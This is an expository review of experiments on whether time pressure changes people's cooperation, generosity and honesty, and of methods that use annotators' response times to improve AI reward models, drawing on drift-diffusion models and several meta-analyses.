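In the first study by Isler and colleagues, players' survey answers suggested that the ten-second limit had not stopped them from deliberating. For their second study, with about 1,600 new participants, the researchers cut the limit to five seconds and kept the ten-second delay for the comparison group. Hurried players took 5.2 seconds on average, so some of them must have missed the deadline.

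Hurried players cooperated slightly less than delayed ones (6.20 tokens against 6.50). The whole difference came from the taking game described in the previous section, where time pressure lowered cooperation by about 6 points. The drop was similar among players who understood the game (5.1 points) and those who did not (5.9), so confusion about the rules is unlikely to explain it.

This is the opposite of the 2012 result, but it isn't strong evidence that people are selfish by instinct. The p-value for the two games combined was 0.043, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05. For the taking game alone it was 0.009, which is more convincing but still comes from one study. The average did not change in the giving game, which is the one that resembles the game Rand and his co-authors used.

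Isler and colleagues also found that 0.8% of players with five seconds gave nothing in the giving game, compared with 4.8% of those who had to wait. This fits the idea that some people decide against giving when they have time to think. But they had not planned this comparison, and the difference reversed in their ten-second study (3.1% and 2.0%), so the evidence is weak. They suggest that a generous habit and a selfish impulse might partly cancel out, leaving a small average effect that conceals larger ones. A later section covers whether time pressure moves different people in different directions.

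### Pooling the experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Rand's first meta-analysis, *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016), covered 67 studies with 17,647 people and included all the main ways of encouraging intuition, not only time limits. He found that intuition increased cooperation in games where selfishness always earns the most, which is where the social heuristics hypothesis predicts an effect. Three statistical checks gave no sign of publication bias.

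The size of that effect depended heavily on whether non-compliant players were included. Figures in Kvarven and colleagues imply that Rand's main estimate, which excluded them, was about 6.1 percentage points, and that including them reduced it to about 4.2. The drop was steeper for time pressure alone, where Bouwmeester and colleagues give Rand's estimates as 4.3 points among compliant players and 1.3 among all players. So the evidence that time limits themselves made people more generous was weak even before the 21-laboratory replication.

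Kvarven and colleagues then pooled 82 experiments with 29,315 participants, including those who had not complied with the instructions. They included only experiments that used real money, no deception, and one-shot games in which all players choose at the same time. Encouraging intuition raised cooperation by a statistically significant average of 2.19 points. But the effects in individual experiments ranged from −9 to 32 points, and about 62% of the variation between experiments was due to something other than chance.

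Most of it came from six experiments in which researchers told players to rely on emotion instead of reason. The estimates below come from the regression Kvarven and colleagues used to compare methods.

| Method of encouraging intuition | Effect on cooperation, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Depletion | 0.4 |
| Time pressure | 0.6 |
| Cognitive load | 1.3 |
| Recalling a time when intuition paid off | 1.8 |
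| Other prompts, such as reading the rules in a foreign language | 3.2 |
| Instructions to rely on emotion | 15.5 |

Without the six emotion experiments, the average falls to 1 point and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.076). The results of the remaining 76 experiments are also fairly consistent. This is evidence against a substantial effect of intuition that appears in some settings but not others, at least when comparing whole experiments. The averages could still hide differences between people if each experiment had a similar mix of participants.

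Kvarven and colleagues also analyzed the preregistered experiments separately, in which researchers have less freedom to choose an analysis after seeing the data. The effect was 0.79 points and not statistically significant. One preregistered study, by Everett and co-workers in 2017, did report that deliberation erodes cooperation even after they had eliminated selection bias. That finding deserves some weight, but when it is pooled with the other preregistered experiments, the overall effect is very small.

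In his 2019 update, which covered 91 experiments, Rand objected that Kvarven and colleagues had found no effect only because they left out games in which players move in turn. Kvarven and colleagues answered that they had already added these games back, under several versions of Rand's own criteria. The effect without the emotion experiments remained small and statistically insignificant each time. Leaving out the non-compliant players made the effect significant again, but selection alone could produce that result.

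### What instructions to follow emotion may measure

The 15-point effect of emotion instructions is the largest in this literature, and it would greatly strengthen the case for the social heuristics hypothesis if it showed what people do on impulse. But players may infer from the instructions what the experimenter wants. A player told to decide with her heart could easily take this as encouragement to be nice, while one told to use her brain might take it as advice to work out what earns her the most and avoid being taken advantage of. Both could then be doing what they think they were asked to do, without relying any more or less on intuition.

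Psychologists call this an experimenter demand effect. Time limits are less prone to it, because a player with ten seconds to decide may guess that the experiment is about speed but has no obvious way to tell whether the researcher expects her to give more or less. Kvarven and colleagues cite experiments by de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, which found that people respond more strongly when researchers make their aim plain.

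It is also possible that emotion instructions make people more intuitive while time limits, cognitive load and depletion do not. Kvarven and colleagues think this less plausible because the social heuristics hypothesis gave no reason in advance to expect emotion instructions to succeed where the other methods failed. That is a fair criticism of the theory, but it doesn't show that players were merely obeying the instructions.

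An experiment could separate the two explanations by using a decision in which emotion and niceness lead to different choices. In the ultimatum game, for example, an insultingly low offer tends to make people angry, and angry people reject it. Players told to "follow your emotions" should reject more low offers if the instruction brings out real feelings, and accept more if they hear it as "be nice".

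Contributions made under an instruction to rely on emotion might look like evidence of warm first impulses when they mostly reflect how people interpret the instruction. An AI system trained on them would then learn about obedience, or about what people believe a warm-hearted person does, which is closer to a stated judgment than to a fast choice.

### How many people a small effect would need

Perhaps the true effect is one or two points, and the experiments are too small to detect it reliably. Contributions vary so much from person to person that a difference of this size is easily lost. For a comparison of two equal groups, the total number of people needed is roughly

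N = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)²

where s is the standard deviation of contributions and d is the true difference between the groups. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of passing it if the effect is real.

Kvarven and colleagues assume a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. Reliably detecting an effect of 1 point would then require 50,176 people. Detecting an effect of 1.8 points, the largest they found in any check that excluded the emotion experiments, would require 15,486. By the same formula, an effect of 2 points would require about 12,500. Even together, the 21 laboratories had only 3,596 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 3.7 points or more.

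Small experiments are also likely to exaggerate the effects they find. The replication protocol asked each laboratory for at least 150 people, a fairly ordinary size for this kind of study. With 150 people, a difference must reach about 13 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 1 point, a laboratory of that size that finds a significant effect in the right direction must be overestimating it at least thirteenfold. This may partly explain why the early findings were so much larger than the later ones, even if nobody did anything wrong.

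A 1-point effect would interest a theorist because it would show that habit has some influence, but it would matter much less to someone deciding whether to train an AI system on quick or slow choices. In a game with $4 at stake, the effect amounts to 4 cents, so hurried and delayed players would, on average, provide almost the same training data.

### Giving money away, and cheating

The results for altruism are similar. In *Altruism, fast and slow?*, Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens pooled experiments with more than 12,000 people and found that encouraging intuition had an overall effect very close to zero. Of the 60 experiments, 57% leaned towards selfishness under intuition and 43% towards generosity, and only a minority of these effects were statistically significant. This is about what one would expect if intuition made no difference on average.

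The work of Kvarven and colleagues also weakens the earlier finding by Rand and colleagues that intuition makes women, but not men, more generous in dictator games. They report that in the larger collection, encouraging intuition had no effect on women and made men less generous, so the sexes still differed, but not in the way Rand and colleagues predicted.

Capraro's 2024 meta-analysis was broader and also covered truth-telling, reciprocity and judgments about moral rules. He concluded that intuition favours self-preservation, so intuition could still affect some social decisions even if it has little effect in the public goods game. His results as a whole don't support the idea that people have a general impulse to be generous to strangers.

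Researchers have had the same argument about honesty. Some hold that people cheat on impulse, and others that people have to think before they cheat. A third view is that people cheat an institution on impulse but have to think before cheating a person. *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered test of this with 764 people in China. Participants rolled a virtual die three times on their phones and were asked to report the first roll, earning one yuan for each point they reported. The program never gave a six on the first roll, so everyone had a chance to gain by lying.

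Some participants had 13 seconds for the whole task, while others could take as long as they liked. The researchers also told some of them that another player would be paid from the same seven-yuan pot, so every extra yuan they claimed would reduce that player's earnings. The other player did not exist. About 27% of the hurried participants cheated, compared with 25% of the others, a difference well within what chance could produce. Time pressure made no significant difference with or without an identifiable victim. People cheated more when they believed that another player would lose money, the reverse of what earlier studies had found.

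The result is another null finding, but it is weaker evidence than the large public goods experiments. The hurried participants took 10.4 seconds on average and the others 14.1, so the limit didn't speed people up much. The researchers also excluded about a third of the 1,151 people they recruited, including 190 who never completed the task. If some of those people ran out of time, and if slower people differ in honesty from quicker ones, excluding them could have hidden a real difference between the groups.

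## Response times of free choices, and their use in training reward models

When there is no time limit, people who decide quickly often give more. Rand, Greene and Nowak reported this pattern in 2012 and ran their time-limit experiments partly to follow it up. *Error-Prone Inference from Response Time* (Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund, 2018) lists two other teams that found it in public goods games. Results from dictator games are mixed. Generous players took longer in one experiment, but equal splits came faster than selfish choices in another.

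When players choose their own pace, anything that affects both their speed and their choices can make the two correlate. The 2012 interpretation was that fast choices are intuitive, so intuition must favour giving. The correlation can also be explained more simply, without assuming two kinds of thinking.

### Changing the payoffs changes who is quick

People choose quickly when one option is clearly better for them, and slowly when the options are nearly tied. In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) give the example of an experimenter who wants to know whether people intuitively prefer ale or bourbon, but stocks excellent ales and poor bourbons. Most people will quickly choose ale, so the experimenter will conclude that ale is the intuitive choice. Another experimenter with poor ales and excellent bourbons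 will conclude the opposite.

In a public goods game, the payoffs have the same role as the stock. Krajbich and colleagues had 175 students, in groups of four, make three decisions each. Every unit contributed to the pot paid each member 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 units, so a player who contributed a unit lost 0.7, 0.5 or 0.1 units overall. The researchers compared the faster half of the players with the slower half.

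| Payment to each member per unit | Average contribution | Quicker half | Slower half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

The quicker half gave more than the slower half only when giving was cheap, and gave much less when it was expensive. If giving were the fast response and keeping the slow one, the quicker half should have given more in every row. The middle row has the same payoffs as the 2012 game. Its difference is in the opposite direction from the 2012 result, but is not statistically significant. Krajbich and colleagues were not surprised, because the 2012 players had contributed slightly more than half their money on average, and the players in their own study contributed slightly less than half.

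In a dictator game, each of 25 people made 70 choices between a selfish split and a more generous one. Selfish choices took about 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1, a significant difference. People chose the selfish split 64% of the time, and the gap in speed was largest for the most selfish people and close to zero for those who chose each split about equally often. The researchers used each person's choices to estimate how much that person valued the other player's money, and from this how much the two options differed in value to that person. When this difference in value was the same, selfish and generous choices took equally long, so the overall gap in speed need not reflect selfish intuitions.

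They could also produce the pattern just by changing which questions they analyzed. In another data set, 41 people chose repeatedly between $25 now and a larger sum later, and impatient choices were not reliably faster than patient ones. When the researchers kept only the questions on which the later sum was fairly unattractive, the same people's impatient choices were significantly faster than their patient ones.

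Krajbich and colleagues point out that none of this rules out a cooperative impulse, and they set aside the experiments with imposed time limits. They argue that a link between speed and giving is not evidence for such an impulse until researchers account for how strongly people prefer one option.

### Conflict and quick mistakes

Rand came to a similar view. In *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015) found that people took longer over intermediate contributions than over giving everything or nothing. Cooperation therefore doesn't simply rise or fall with response time, and a study can find a link in either direction depending on which extreme more of its players choose. When the researchers made players feel more torn between their own interest and the group's, the players slowed down and made more intermediate choices. Encouraging intuition raised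 cooperation but didn't make people less conflicted or their choices more extreme, so being slow and being reflective seem to be different things.

Andrighetto, Capraro and colleagues, in *Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation*, found the same thing when they pooled eight studies with 5,232 people. They sorted the players by how much weight each put on other people's outcomes. Faster players cooperated more among those who cared a lot about others, but less among individualists.

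Quick players might also look generous because of mistakes, since a selfish player in the usual public goods game can only err by contributing too much. Recalde and colleagues designed a game in which some mistakes are visible. Four players each have $10. In one version a selfish player does best by contributing $3, and in the other by contributing $7. In both versions, the group does best if everyone contributes $9. Contributing less than the selfish optimum costs both the player and the others money, so neither a selfish nor a generous person has a reason to do it.

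Players who took a minute longer gave $1.14 less on average in the $3 version, which looks like the familiar pattern, but $0.96 more in the $7 version. Quick players contributed about the same amount in both versions, despite very different payoffs, and made more of the visible mistakes. The same happened when the experimenters imposed a time limit. Recalde and colleagues add that strong preferences alone would not explain the reversal, since unusually generous people should be quick in both versions.

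It is less clear that these players were merely careless. Evans and Rand (2018) describe intuition as insensitive to the details of the situation. A player who habitually gives about $6 of every $10 would ignore the change in payoffs just as a careless one would, and in the $7 version her habit would hurt everyone, including herself. Recalde and colleagues do not try to establish why people made the mistakes. Whether the cause is habit or inattention, a quick contribution of $6 is poor evidence of how much a player wants the others to have.

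### What response times can still show

Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016), in *Rethinking fast and slow*, agree that nobody should call a choice intuitive just because it was fast. They call this mistake the labelling fallacy and note that prominent dual-process theorists had already rejected it. But they object that the critique covers only theories that attach such labels, and not the newer models mentioned in the first section, in which a conflict between two first responses triggers deliberation. An experimenter can test those models by varying the conflict and timing the answers.

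Their example is a puzzle about Paul, who is drawn from a group in which 99.5% are nurses. He is almost certainly a nurse, but the description of him fits a doctor. Most people go with the description. In one experiment, those who did took about five seconds longer when it conflicted with the percentages than when the two agreed.

A theory with only one process can explain that delay too, since people choose slowly between options that appeal to them almost equally. Pennycook and colleagues think a further result is harder for it to explain. When the numbers were less extreme, such as 700 in 1,000 instead of 995, the delay shrank for people who went with the description, but people who went with the numbers took as long as before. They think the second group spends its time overriding the stereotype, which is equally tempting in both versions, while more people in the first group fail to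 notice any conflict when the numbers are moderate, and so don't slow down.

This is a reasonable defence of timing as a laboratory tool, but it holds only if the experimenter varied the conflict on purpose. Nobody has done that for ordinary choices, so a record of them won't by itself show whether a quick contributor acted on intuition.

### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model makes the link between preference and response time exact. It represents a player's leaning as a point that starts at zero on a line between "keep" at −b and "contribute" at +b. As she considers the choice, each thing she notices or remembers moves the point a little. The point moves at an average rate v, called the drift, with random variation around it. She makes whichever choice the point reaches first.

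The drift represents how much more she values contributing than keeping, and it is negative if she would rather keep the money. The boundary b represents how much evidence she wants before committing herself. With the size of the jitter fixed at one unit, the model gives

P(contribute) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv))

mean time = b × tanh(bv) / v

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as bv grows. When v is zero, the mean time is b². The table shows a careful player and a hasty one, with time in arbitrary units.

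| Drift v | Contributes, b = 2 | Mean time, b = 2 | Contributes, b = 1 | Mean time, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4.00 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 73% | 3.70 | 62% | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 3.05 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 98% | 1.93 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 99.97% | 1.00 | 98% | 0.48 |

Stronger preferences make choices quicker and more consistent. But for a fixed drift and boundary, the mean time is the same whichever option the player chooses. A selfish person's generous choices in the dictator game were slow because they came mostly from questions where she was nearly indifferent. Her selfish choices on those questions were also slow.

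The mean response time also depends on the boundary b. When a preference is fairly strong, the mean time is close to b/v, so halving b shortens it about as much as doubling the drift v does. A quick answer can therefore come from someone who has a strong preference or from someone who didn't wait for much evidence. The latter make more mistakes, which fits what Recalde and colleagues found.

The simplest way to represent a deadline is as a lower b. A player with v = 0.5 contributes 88% of the time when b is 2 and 73% when b is 1. A player with v = −0.5 contributes 12% of the time when b is 2 and 27% when b is 1. The deadline doesn't change what either player wants, but it makes their choices less reliable, so both contribution rates move closer to 50%.

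In a group, this noise can look like a change in preferences. If 70% of the players lean towards keeping (v = −0.5) and 30% towards contributing (v = 0.5), the contribution rate rises from 35% to 41% when b falls from 2 to 1. An experimenter might report this six-point rise as an effect of intuition on generosity. If the proportions were reversed, the rate would fall by six points, and in an evenly divided group it would not change.

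A real deadline may do more than lower b. According to Spiliopoulos and Ortmann, people under time pressure take in less information, search faster and attend to only some features of their options. A player who looks only at her own payoff in effect has a different drift. She might also start closer to one boundary, as the next section discusses. But noise alone can change the average choice, so a difference between hurried and unhurried players doesn't establish that they have different preferences.

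### Why response times help a reward model

The choice formula is the Bradley-Terry model again, with 2bv as the difference between the two scores. AI developers can therefore infer only the product of b and v from choices, which is a weakness of ordinary preference data. A cautious rater with a mild preference for an answer (b = 2, v = 0.5) and a hasty rater with a stronger preference for it (b = 1, v = 1) each pick it 88% of the time, but their response times are 3.05 and 0.76.

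One way to estimate the strength of a preference is to record each pick as +1 or −1, average the picks, and divide by the average response time. In the model, the result is v/b, which is proportional to that strength. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li et al., 2024) builds on the same model, with a learning system that chooses which comparisons to show a person and assumes a simple linear formula for what the person likes. Adding response times let such a system learn from substantially fewer answers.

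Developers who train language models usually collect comparisons in bulk and use neural networks as reward models. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) extended the approach to this setting and proved that it helps most where raters nearly always agree. For linear reward models, the error from picks alone grows exponentially with the size of the true differences between answers, while the error from picks and times together grows only polynomially. With b = 1, for example, a rater picks the worse answer about once in 400 comparisons when v is 3, and about once in 3,000 when v is 4. Telling these cases apart from picks alone would take thousands of comparisons, but the mean response times, 0.33 and 0.25, differ by a quarter.

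The difficulty is that each pair of answers usually gets one rating, so the developer has to estimate the average time for that pair, and any error in the estimate spoils the score. The method of Sawarni and colleagues first makes a rough guess, r₀, at the difference in scores, for example from the picks alone. It also estimates the average time, t. It then looks for the r that minimises the average of

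(Y − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)²

where Y is the pick (+1 or −1) and T is the time the rater actually took. The middle term corrects for the gap between the actual time and the estimate.

Suppose the true r and b are both 1, so the average pick and the average time are both 0.76, and suppose the time estimate is 10% too high. Dividing the average pick by this estimate gives 0.91, an error of 9%. With the correction, and a first guess that is also 10% too high, the result is 1.01, an error of only 1%, because the correction multiplies the two errors together.

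### Ranking within one annotator

Some annotators are simply faster than others, and the formulas above can account for this only if each person's b is known. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) avoids the formulas and uses only the order of the times, and only within groups of comparable picks, such as those made by one annotator. It assumes that when an annotator decides faster about one pair than about another, her preference is probably stronger for the first pair.

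For two of her picks, let s₁ be the reward model's score gap in favour of the answer she chose faster, and s₂ the gap for the slower pick. Training adjusts the model to raise

e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1) × e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)

The 1 in each bracket stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, ranked last, which pushes both gaps to be positive so that the model matches her picks. The expression equals 0.49 if the gaps are 2 for the fast pick and 1 for the slow one, and 0.22 if they are swapped, so training favors a larger gap for the faster pick. With only one pick in a group, the method reduces to Bradley-Terry, which is convenient when some response times are missing.

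On artificial data, the method matched Bradley-Terry's performance with 61 to 83% as many comparisons. It kept an advantage even when the simulated times were noisy and the simulated annotators worked at different speeds.

### Annotators who want different things

Disagreement among annotators can also mislead a reward model. Suppose 70% mildly prefer answer A (drift v = 0.5) and 30% strongly prefer answer B (v = −2), all with b = 1. Then annotators pick A about 52% of the time, and a Bradley-Terry model scores A higher, however many such choices it is trained on. But the average drift is −0.25, so B is the better answer if strength of feeling counts.

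In this example, picks of B take 0.65 on average and picks of A take 0.92, because the people who care most are choosing B. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use response times to estimate the average drift across the pool. They count each pick as +1 or −1, multiply it by a weight that depends on its time, and average the results. For very short times t, the weight is close to b/t − 1/b, so the fastest picks count heavily, while very slow ones count for almost nothing. The researchers proved that this estimate equals the true average drift in expectation, however preferences vary across the pool. The method works even if every annotator is anonymous and answers only once.

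The method needs a value for b, which Echenique and colleagues estimate from the fastest responses in the pool. The idea is that even people with strong preferences need some time to reach a boundary, and very short response times are rarer when the boundary is further away.

The method's weak point is its assumption that everyone has the same b. An annotator with b = 1 and v = 0.5 has an average response time of 0.92. If the method assumes that her b is 2, it infers a drift of about 2.2 from that time and treats her as caring more than four times as much as she does. The average would then give more say to impatient people, although it was meant to favor people who care more. With one answer per person, nobody can check whether the assumed b is right. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between annotators and discuss possible adjustments, but if raters are paid by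 the task, large differences in b seem likely to cause problems in practice.

### Tests with real people's times

Many of the encouraging results come from simulated response times. Sawarni and colleagues used real images and captions from the public data set Pick-a-Pic, but an existing scoring model supplied the "true" preferences, and the drift-diffusion model generated both the picks and the times. Such a test can show that the mathematics works when its assumptions hold, but not whether people's behavior meets those assumptions.

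Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, used real response times from a data set in which 42 people chose one food from each pair. They trained a small language model to read a few of a person's choices and predict the next one. The table lists their result with the others.

| Test | Response times | Result of using them |
|---|---|---|
| Sawarni and colleagues, image preferences | Simulated | Lower error than from picks alone |
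| Kaufmann and colleagues, artificial data | Simulated | Same performance from 61–83% of the data |
| Echenique and colleagues, money now or later | Real, 98 people | Similarity to the target of 0.998, against about 0.994 |
| Sun and colleagues, food choices | Real, 42 people | Accuracy for new people of 70.5%, against 63.1% |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, comparisons of text | Real, 227 people | No useful signal |

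The gain in the study of choices between money now and money later is small because the choices alone already came very close to the target, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match in direction. Sun and colleagues found the larger gain, but it shrank to 2.4 points when the model saw only four of a new person's choices instead of 16. In their simulations, response times improved accuracy for new kinds of people but slightly lowered it for people like those in the training data.

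The last row matters most for language models because it is the only one in which real people compared pieces of text. It comes from MultiPref, a data set that records how long annotators took. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the times were uninformative because annotators also had to rate each answer's qualities and justify their picks. Information about preference strength was still useful. When the researchers ranked comparisons by how much four annotators agreed, the reward model scored 3 points higher than Bradley-Terry on a separate benchmark.

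Reading time may be a problem even with a simpler task. Sawarni and colleagues note that the recorded time includes the time a person needs to take in the options, and that for text this may depend on the text itself. If a rater spends 40 seconds reading two long answers and two seconds choosing between them, small differences in reading time will hide any difference in deciding time. Choices between snacks or sums of money involve hardly any reading. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann also warn that extremely fast responses often come from people who aren't taking the task seriously. A method that treats faster choices as stronger preferences will therefore give the most weight to a bored rater's random clicks.

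Most developers can't use these methods yet. Echenique and colleagues say that the standard preference data sets for language models don't record response times, although logging them would take little work.

### Intuition or strong preference

Suppose the invented player from the first section contributes after two seconds, with nobody hurrying her. Under the methods above, her speed would count as evidence that she strongly prefers contributing, so the choice would get extra weight. Someone who accepts the social heuristics hypothesis and takes speed as a sign of intuition would instead attribute the choice to a habit from daily life, and would trust her slower choices more.

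Changing the payoffs should help to separate preference from habit, because people who give out of preference respond to what giving costs and achieves, while people who give out of habit largely ignore it. In the experiment by Krajbich and colleagues, the quicker half gave 14% when giving was expensive and 70% when it was cheap, which looks much more like preference. By contrast, the quick players in the experiments by Recalde and colleagues barely responded to the payoffs.

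The experiments' designs may explain the difference. Krajbich and colleagues showed every player all three payoffs and excluded the 29 people who failed the comprehension questions. In the main experiment by Recalde and colleagues, each player saw only one version of a game with complicated payoffs. Perhaps quick choices reflect preferences when people understand the consequences, and habits or mistakes when they don't. Comparing two long answers from an AI system on an unfamiliar subject seems closer to the case where people don't understand.

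Developers could test this by asking their raters to judge some of their fastest comparisons again, with a minimum time before they can answer. If the raters were fast because they had strong preferences, they should almost always make the same pick. Frequent, random reversals would point to haste. If the reversals mostly went one way, for instance from the more confident answer to the more accurate one, the first picks probably reflected a shared first impression that the raters gave up on reflection.

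## How the effect of time pressure differs between people

An average effect near zero, like the one in the 21-laboratory replication, could mean that time pressure changes nobody's choice, or that it makes some people more generous and others more selfish. Suppose a ten-second limit raises giving from 60% to 80% of the money for half the players and lowers it from 40% to 20% for the other half. The average is 50% with or without the limit, although each player's giving has changed by 20 percentage points.

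The standard experiment is poorly suited to detecting differences in how time pressure affects people, because each player decides only once. If hurrying makes some people contribute more and others less, the hurried group's contributions should be more spread out, but that is indirect evidence. A better design has the same person decide many times, sometimes in a hurry and sometimes not.

### A head start for one option

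Chen and Krajbich (2018), in *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, had 102 people make 200 choices each in small dictator games. In one game, the player could take 95 and leave the other person 18, or take 85 and leave them 21. Players had two seconds to make each of 50 choices, had to look at the options for ten seconds before making each of another 50, and had no time limit on the other 100.

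People who were prosocial when they had no time limit became more prosocial with two seconds to decide, and selfish people became more selfish. An enforced delay made selfish people less selfish. It also seemed to make prosocial people less prosocial, but that change was small enough to be due to chance.

Noise can't explain this result, because in the simple drift-diffusion model of the previous section a deadline moves everyone's choices towards 50%, so prosocial and selfish people should have become more alike. Chen and Krajbich therefore let the process start closer to one boundary than the other. A person who starts close to "give" needs little evidence to choose it, and a deadline makes the starting point matter more because there is less time for evidence to outweigh it.

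With unit noise, boundaries at −b (keep) and +b (give), drift v and starting point s, the probability of giving is

P(give) = (1 − e^(−2v(s + b))) / (1 − e^(−4vb))

The table compares two invented players. Both have a drift of −0.5, so the longer they consider the options, the more they favour keeping the money. One starts 0.4 towards giving, and the other has no head start.

| Boundary b | Gives, starting at 0.4 | Gives, starting at 0 |
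|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% | 38% |
| 1 | 48% | 27% |
| 1.5 | 30% | 18% |
| 3 | 7% | 5% |

When b is 0.5, she starts only 0.1 away from giving and 0.9 away from keeping, so she usually gives before her drift has much effect. When b is 1.5, the distances are 1.1 and 1.9, and the drift usually leads her to keep. Her behavior matches the social heuristics hypothesis, which says people are generous at first and selfish on reflection, but the model produces it with only one process.

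Most people in the experiment were probably not like her, because their starting points tended to favour the option they generally preferred. Chen and Krajbich estimated the starting points from choices made without a time limit, on a scale from 0 (the prosocial boundary) to 1 (the selfish boundary). The average was 0.45 for people who were more prosocial under pressure than after a delay, and 0.56 for people who were more selfish under pressure. The difference is modest, but the estimates come from a separate set of choices, so the model wasn't merely fitted to the pattern it was meant to explain. Women were no more likely than men to become more prosocial under pressure (43% of women and 48% of men did), which is further evidence against the idea that women in particular give on impulse.

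Chen and Krajbich suggest that people who usually end up choosing the same kind of option move their starting point towards it to save time. If so, a hurried choice partly reflects the person's earlier choices. This is a kind of habit, but it comes from the person's own preferences, whereas in the social heuristics hypothesis habits come from behaviour that is usually advantageous in daily life. The model does not include the origin of the starting point, and upbringing or the experimenter's instructions could also set it.

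It is a little odd to say that someone leans towards "the selfish option" before she has seen which option that is. Chen and Krajbich suggest that people may begin by scanning their own payoffs, so the apparent lean might come from where they look first.

### What people look at first

Teoh, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice*, tracked the eyes of 60 people as they decided whether to accept a series of proposed payments to themselves and a partner. If they rejected a proposal, both people would get $50 instead. They took 0.86 seconds on average with a 1.5-second limit and 3.71 seconds with a ten-second limit.

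Under the short limit, people looked more at their own amount than at their partner's for roughly the first 0.3 seconds. With ten seconds, they showed no reliable bias. Where people looked also varied more from person to person under the short limit, and those who cared more about their partner's payment were less drawn to their own.

The short limit lowered the share of generous choices from 41% to 37%, but this drop did not appear in two repetitions of the experiment. The results also did not match Chen and Krajbich's on individual differences. How generous a person was with ten seconds did not predict whether the short limit would make her more or less generous. Instead, people who were very generous or very selfish under the short limit became more moderate when they had longer.

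Teoh and colleagues think attention explains these changes better than a starting bias does. Their model, which used each person's eye movements, predicted changes in generosity under pressure with a correlation of 0.48, against 0.22 for a version of Chen and Krajbich's model. Their simulations suggest that when researchers fit a model without gaze data, the effect of early looking can appear as a starting bias. A starting point estimated from choices and response times alone is therefore hard to interpret, though this doesn't make the earlier finding wrong, since both teams think people may look at their own payoff first.

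Where people look could simply reflect what they care about, so the researchers ran a second experiment online. Its 200 participants had to click to reveal each amount, and on some trials the researchers chose which amount they had to reveal first. Under time pressure, participants chose more generously when they had to see their partner's amount first than when they had to see their own first. With ten seconds to choose, the effect was about a fifth as large and too small to distinguish from chance. Because the researchers had set the order, differences in people's values can't explain the effect.

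In *Information Prioritization Underpins the Flexible Expression of Social Preferences Under Time Constraints* (Teoh, Cho and Hutcherson, 2025), 100 people faced choices like these in a dictator game and another 100 in a version of the ultimatum game, where the partner could veto the choice. Players moved the mouse over an amount to see it, so the researchers could record which amounts each player had seen before choosing.

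| | Dictator, 1.5 s | Dictator, 10 s | Ultimatum, 1.5 s | Ultimatum, 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response time | 1.07 s | 2.20 s | 1.10 s | 2.18 s |
| Looks at an amount, per choice | 1.39 | 2.17 | 1.66 | 2.21 |
| Choices made without seeing both amounts | 60% | 6% | 33% | 3% |

So in most of their hurried dictator games, players decided without seeing one of the two amounts. Suppose a player accepts a proposal that pays her $60 and her partner $10, when the alternative is $50 each. An observer would infer that she values a dollar for her partner at less than a quarter of a dollar for herself, because she gained $10 by making him lose $40. But if she saw only the $60, she didn't knowingly make that trade. She could have guessed that he would lose something, since more for one player nearly always meant less for the other, but not whether he would lose $5 or $40.

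The players had also answered a standard questionnaire on how they would divide money with a stranger. Those who gave more selfish answers tended to look at their own amount first, especially under a short time limit. Time pressure also slightly widened the gap in generosity between more and less prosocial people, as Chen and Krajbich would expect, but the evidence for this is weak in the dictator game. Once the researchers accounted for what people had looked at first, the questionnaire scores no longer helped to explain the effect of time pressure.

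However, the short limit reduced generosity on average in both games, and in the ultimatum game even the most prosocial players became less generous. This doesn't fit a simple rule that pressure makes generous people more generous. Teoh and colleagues point out that even their prosocial players cared more about their own payment than their partner's, so players rushing to find the most important number would often look first at their own. They also excluded 239 of the 439 people they recruited, many for failing basic checks or for often choosing without looking at either amount. The results may therefore not hold for less attentive people, who are likely to be common in a large online data set.

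### Answering the same question twice

*Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices* (Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys, 2021) examines how often thinking changes a person's answer. In its two-response method, a player gives a first answer within a few seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses in a grid. She then sees the same question with nothing to remember, and can take as long as she likes to give a final answer.

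In the first experiment with a public goods game, players switched from contributing to keeping their points in 10.6% of cases, and from keeping to contributing in 6.1%. Thinking changed nearly 17% of the answers, but it lowered the contribution rate by only 4.5 percentage points because the changes partly cancelled out. In a dictator game, 7.6% of answers became more selfish and 8.8% more generous, a net change of about one percentage point. An experiment that compared only the averages of hurried and delayed players would show almost no effect in the dictator game, although about one answer in six had changed.

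Bago and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of the changes in the public goods game fits the social heuristics hypothesis, but they object that the hypothesis explains few of the choices. Whether people ended up keeping their points or contributing them, most had wanted to do so from the start. This was still true when the researchers shortened the deadline, made the memory task harder and required at least ten seconds of thought before the final answer.

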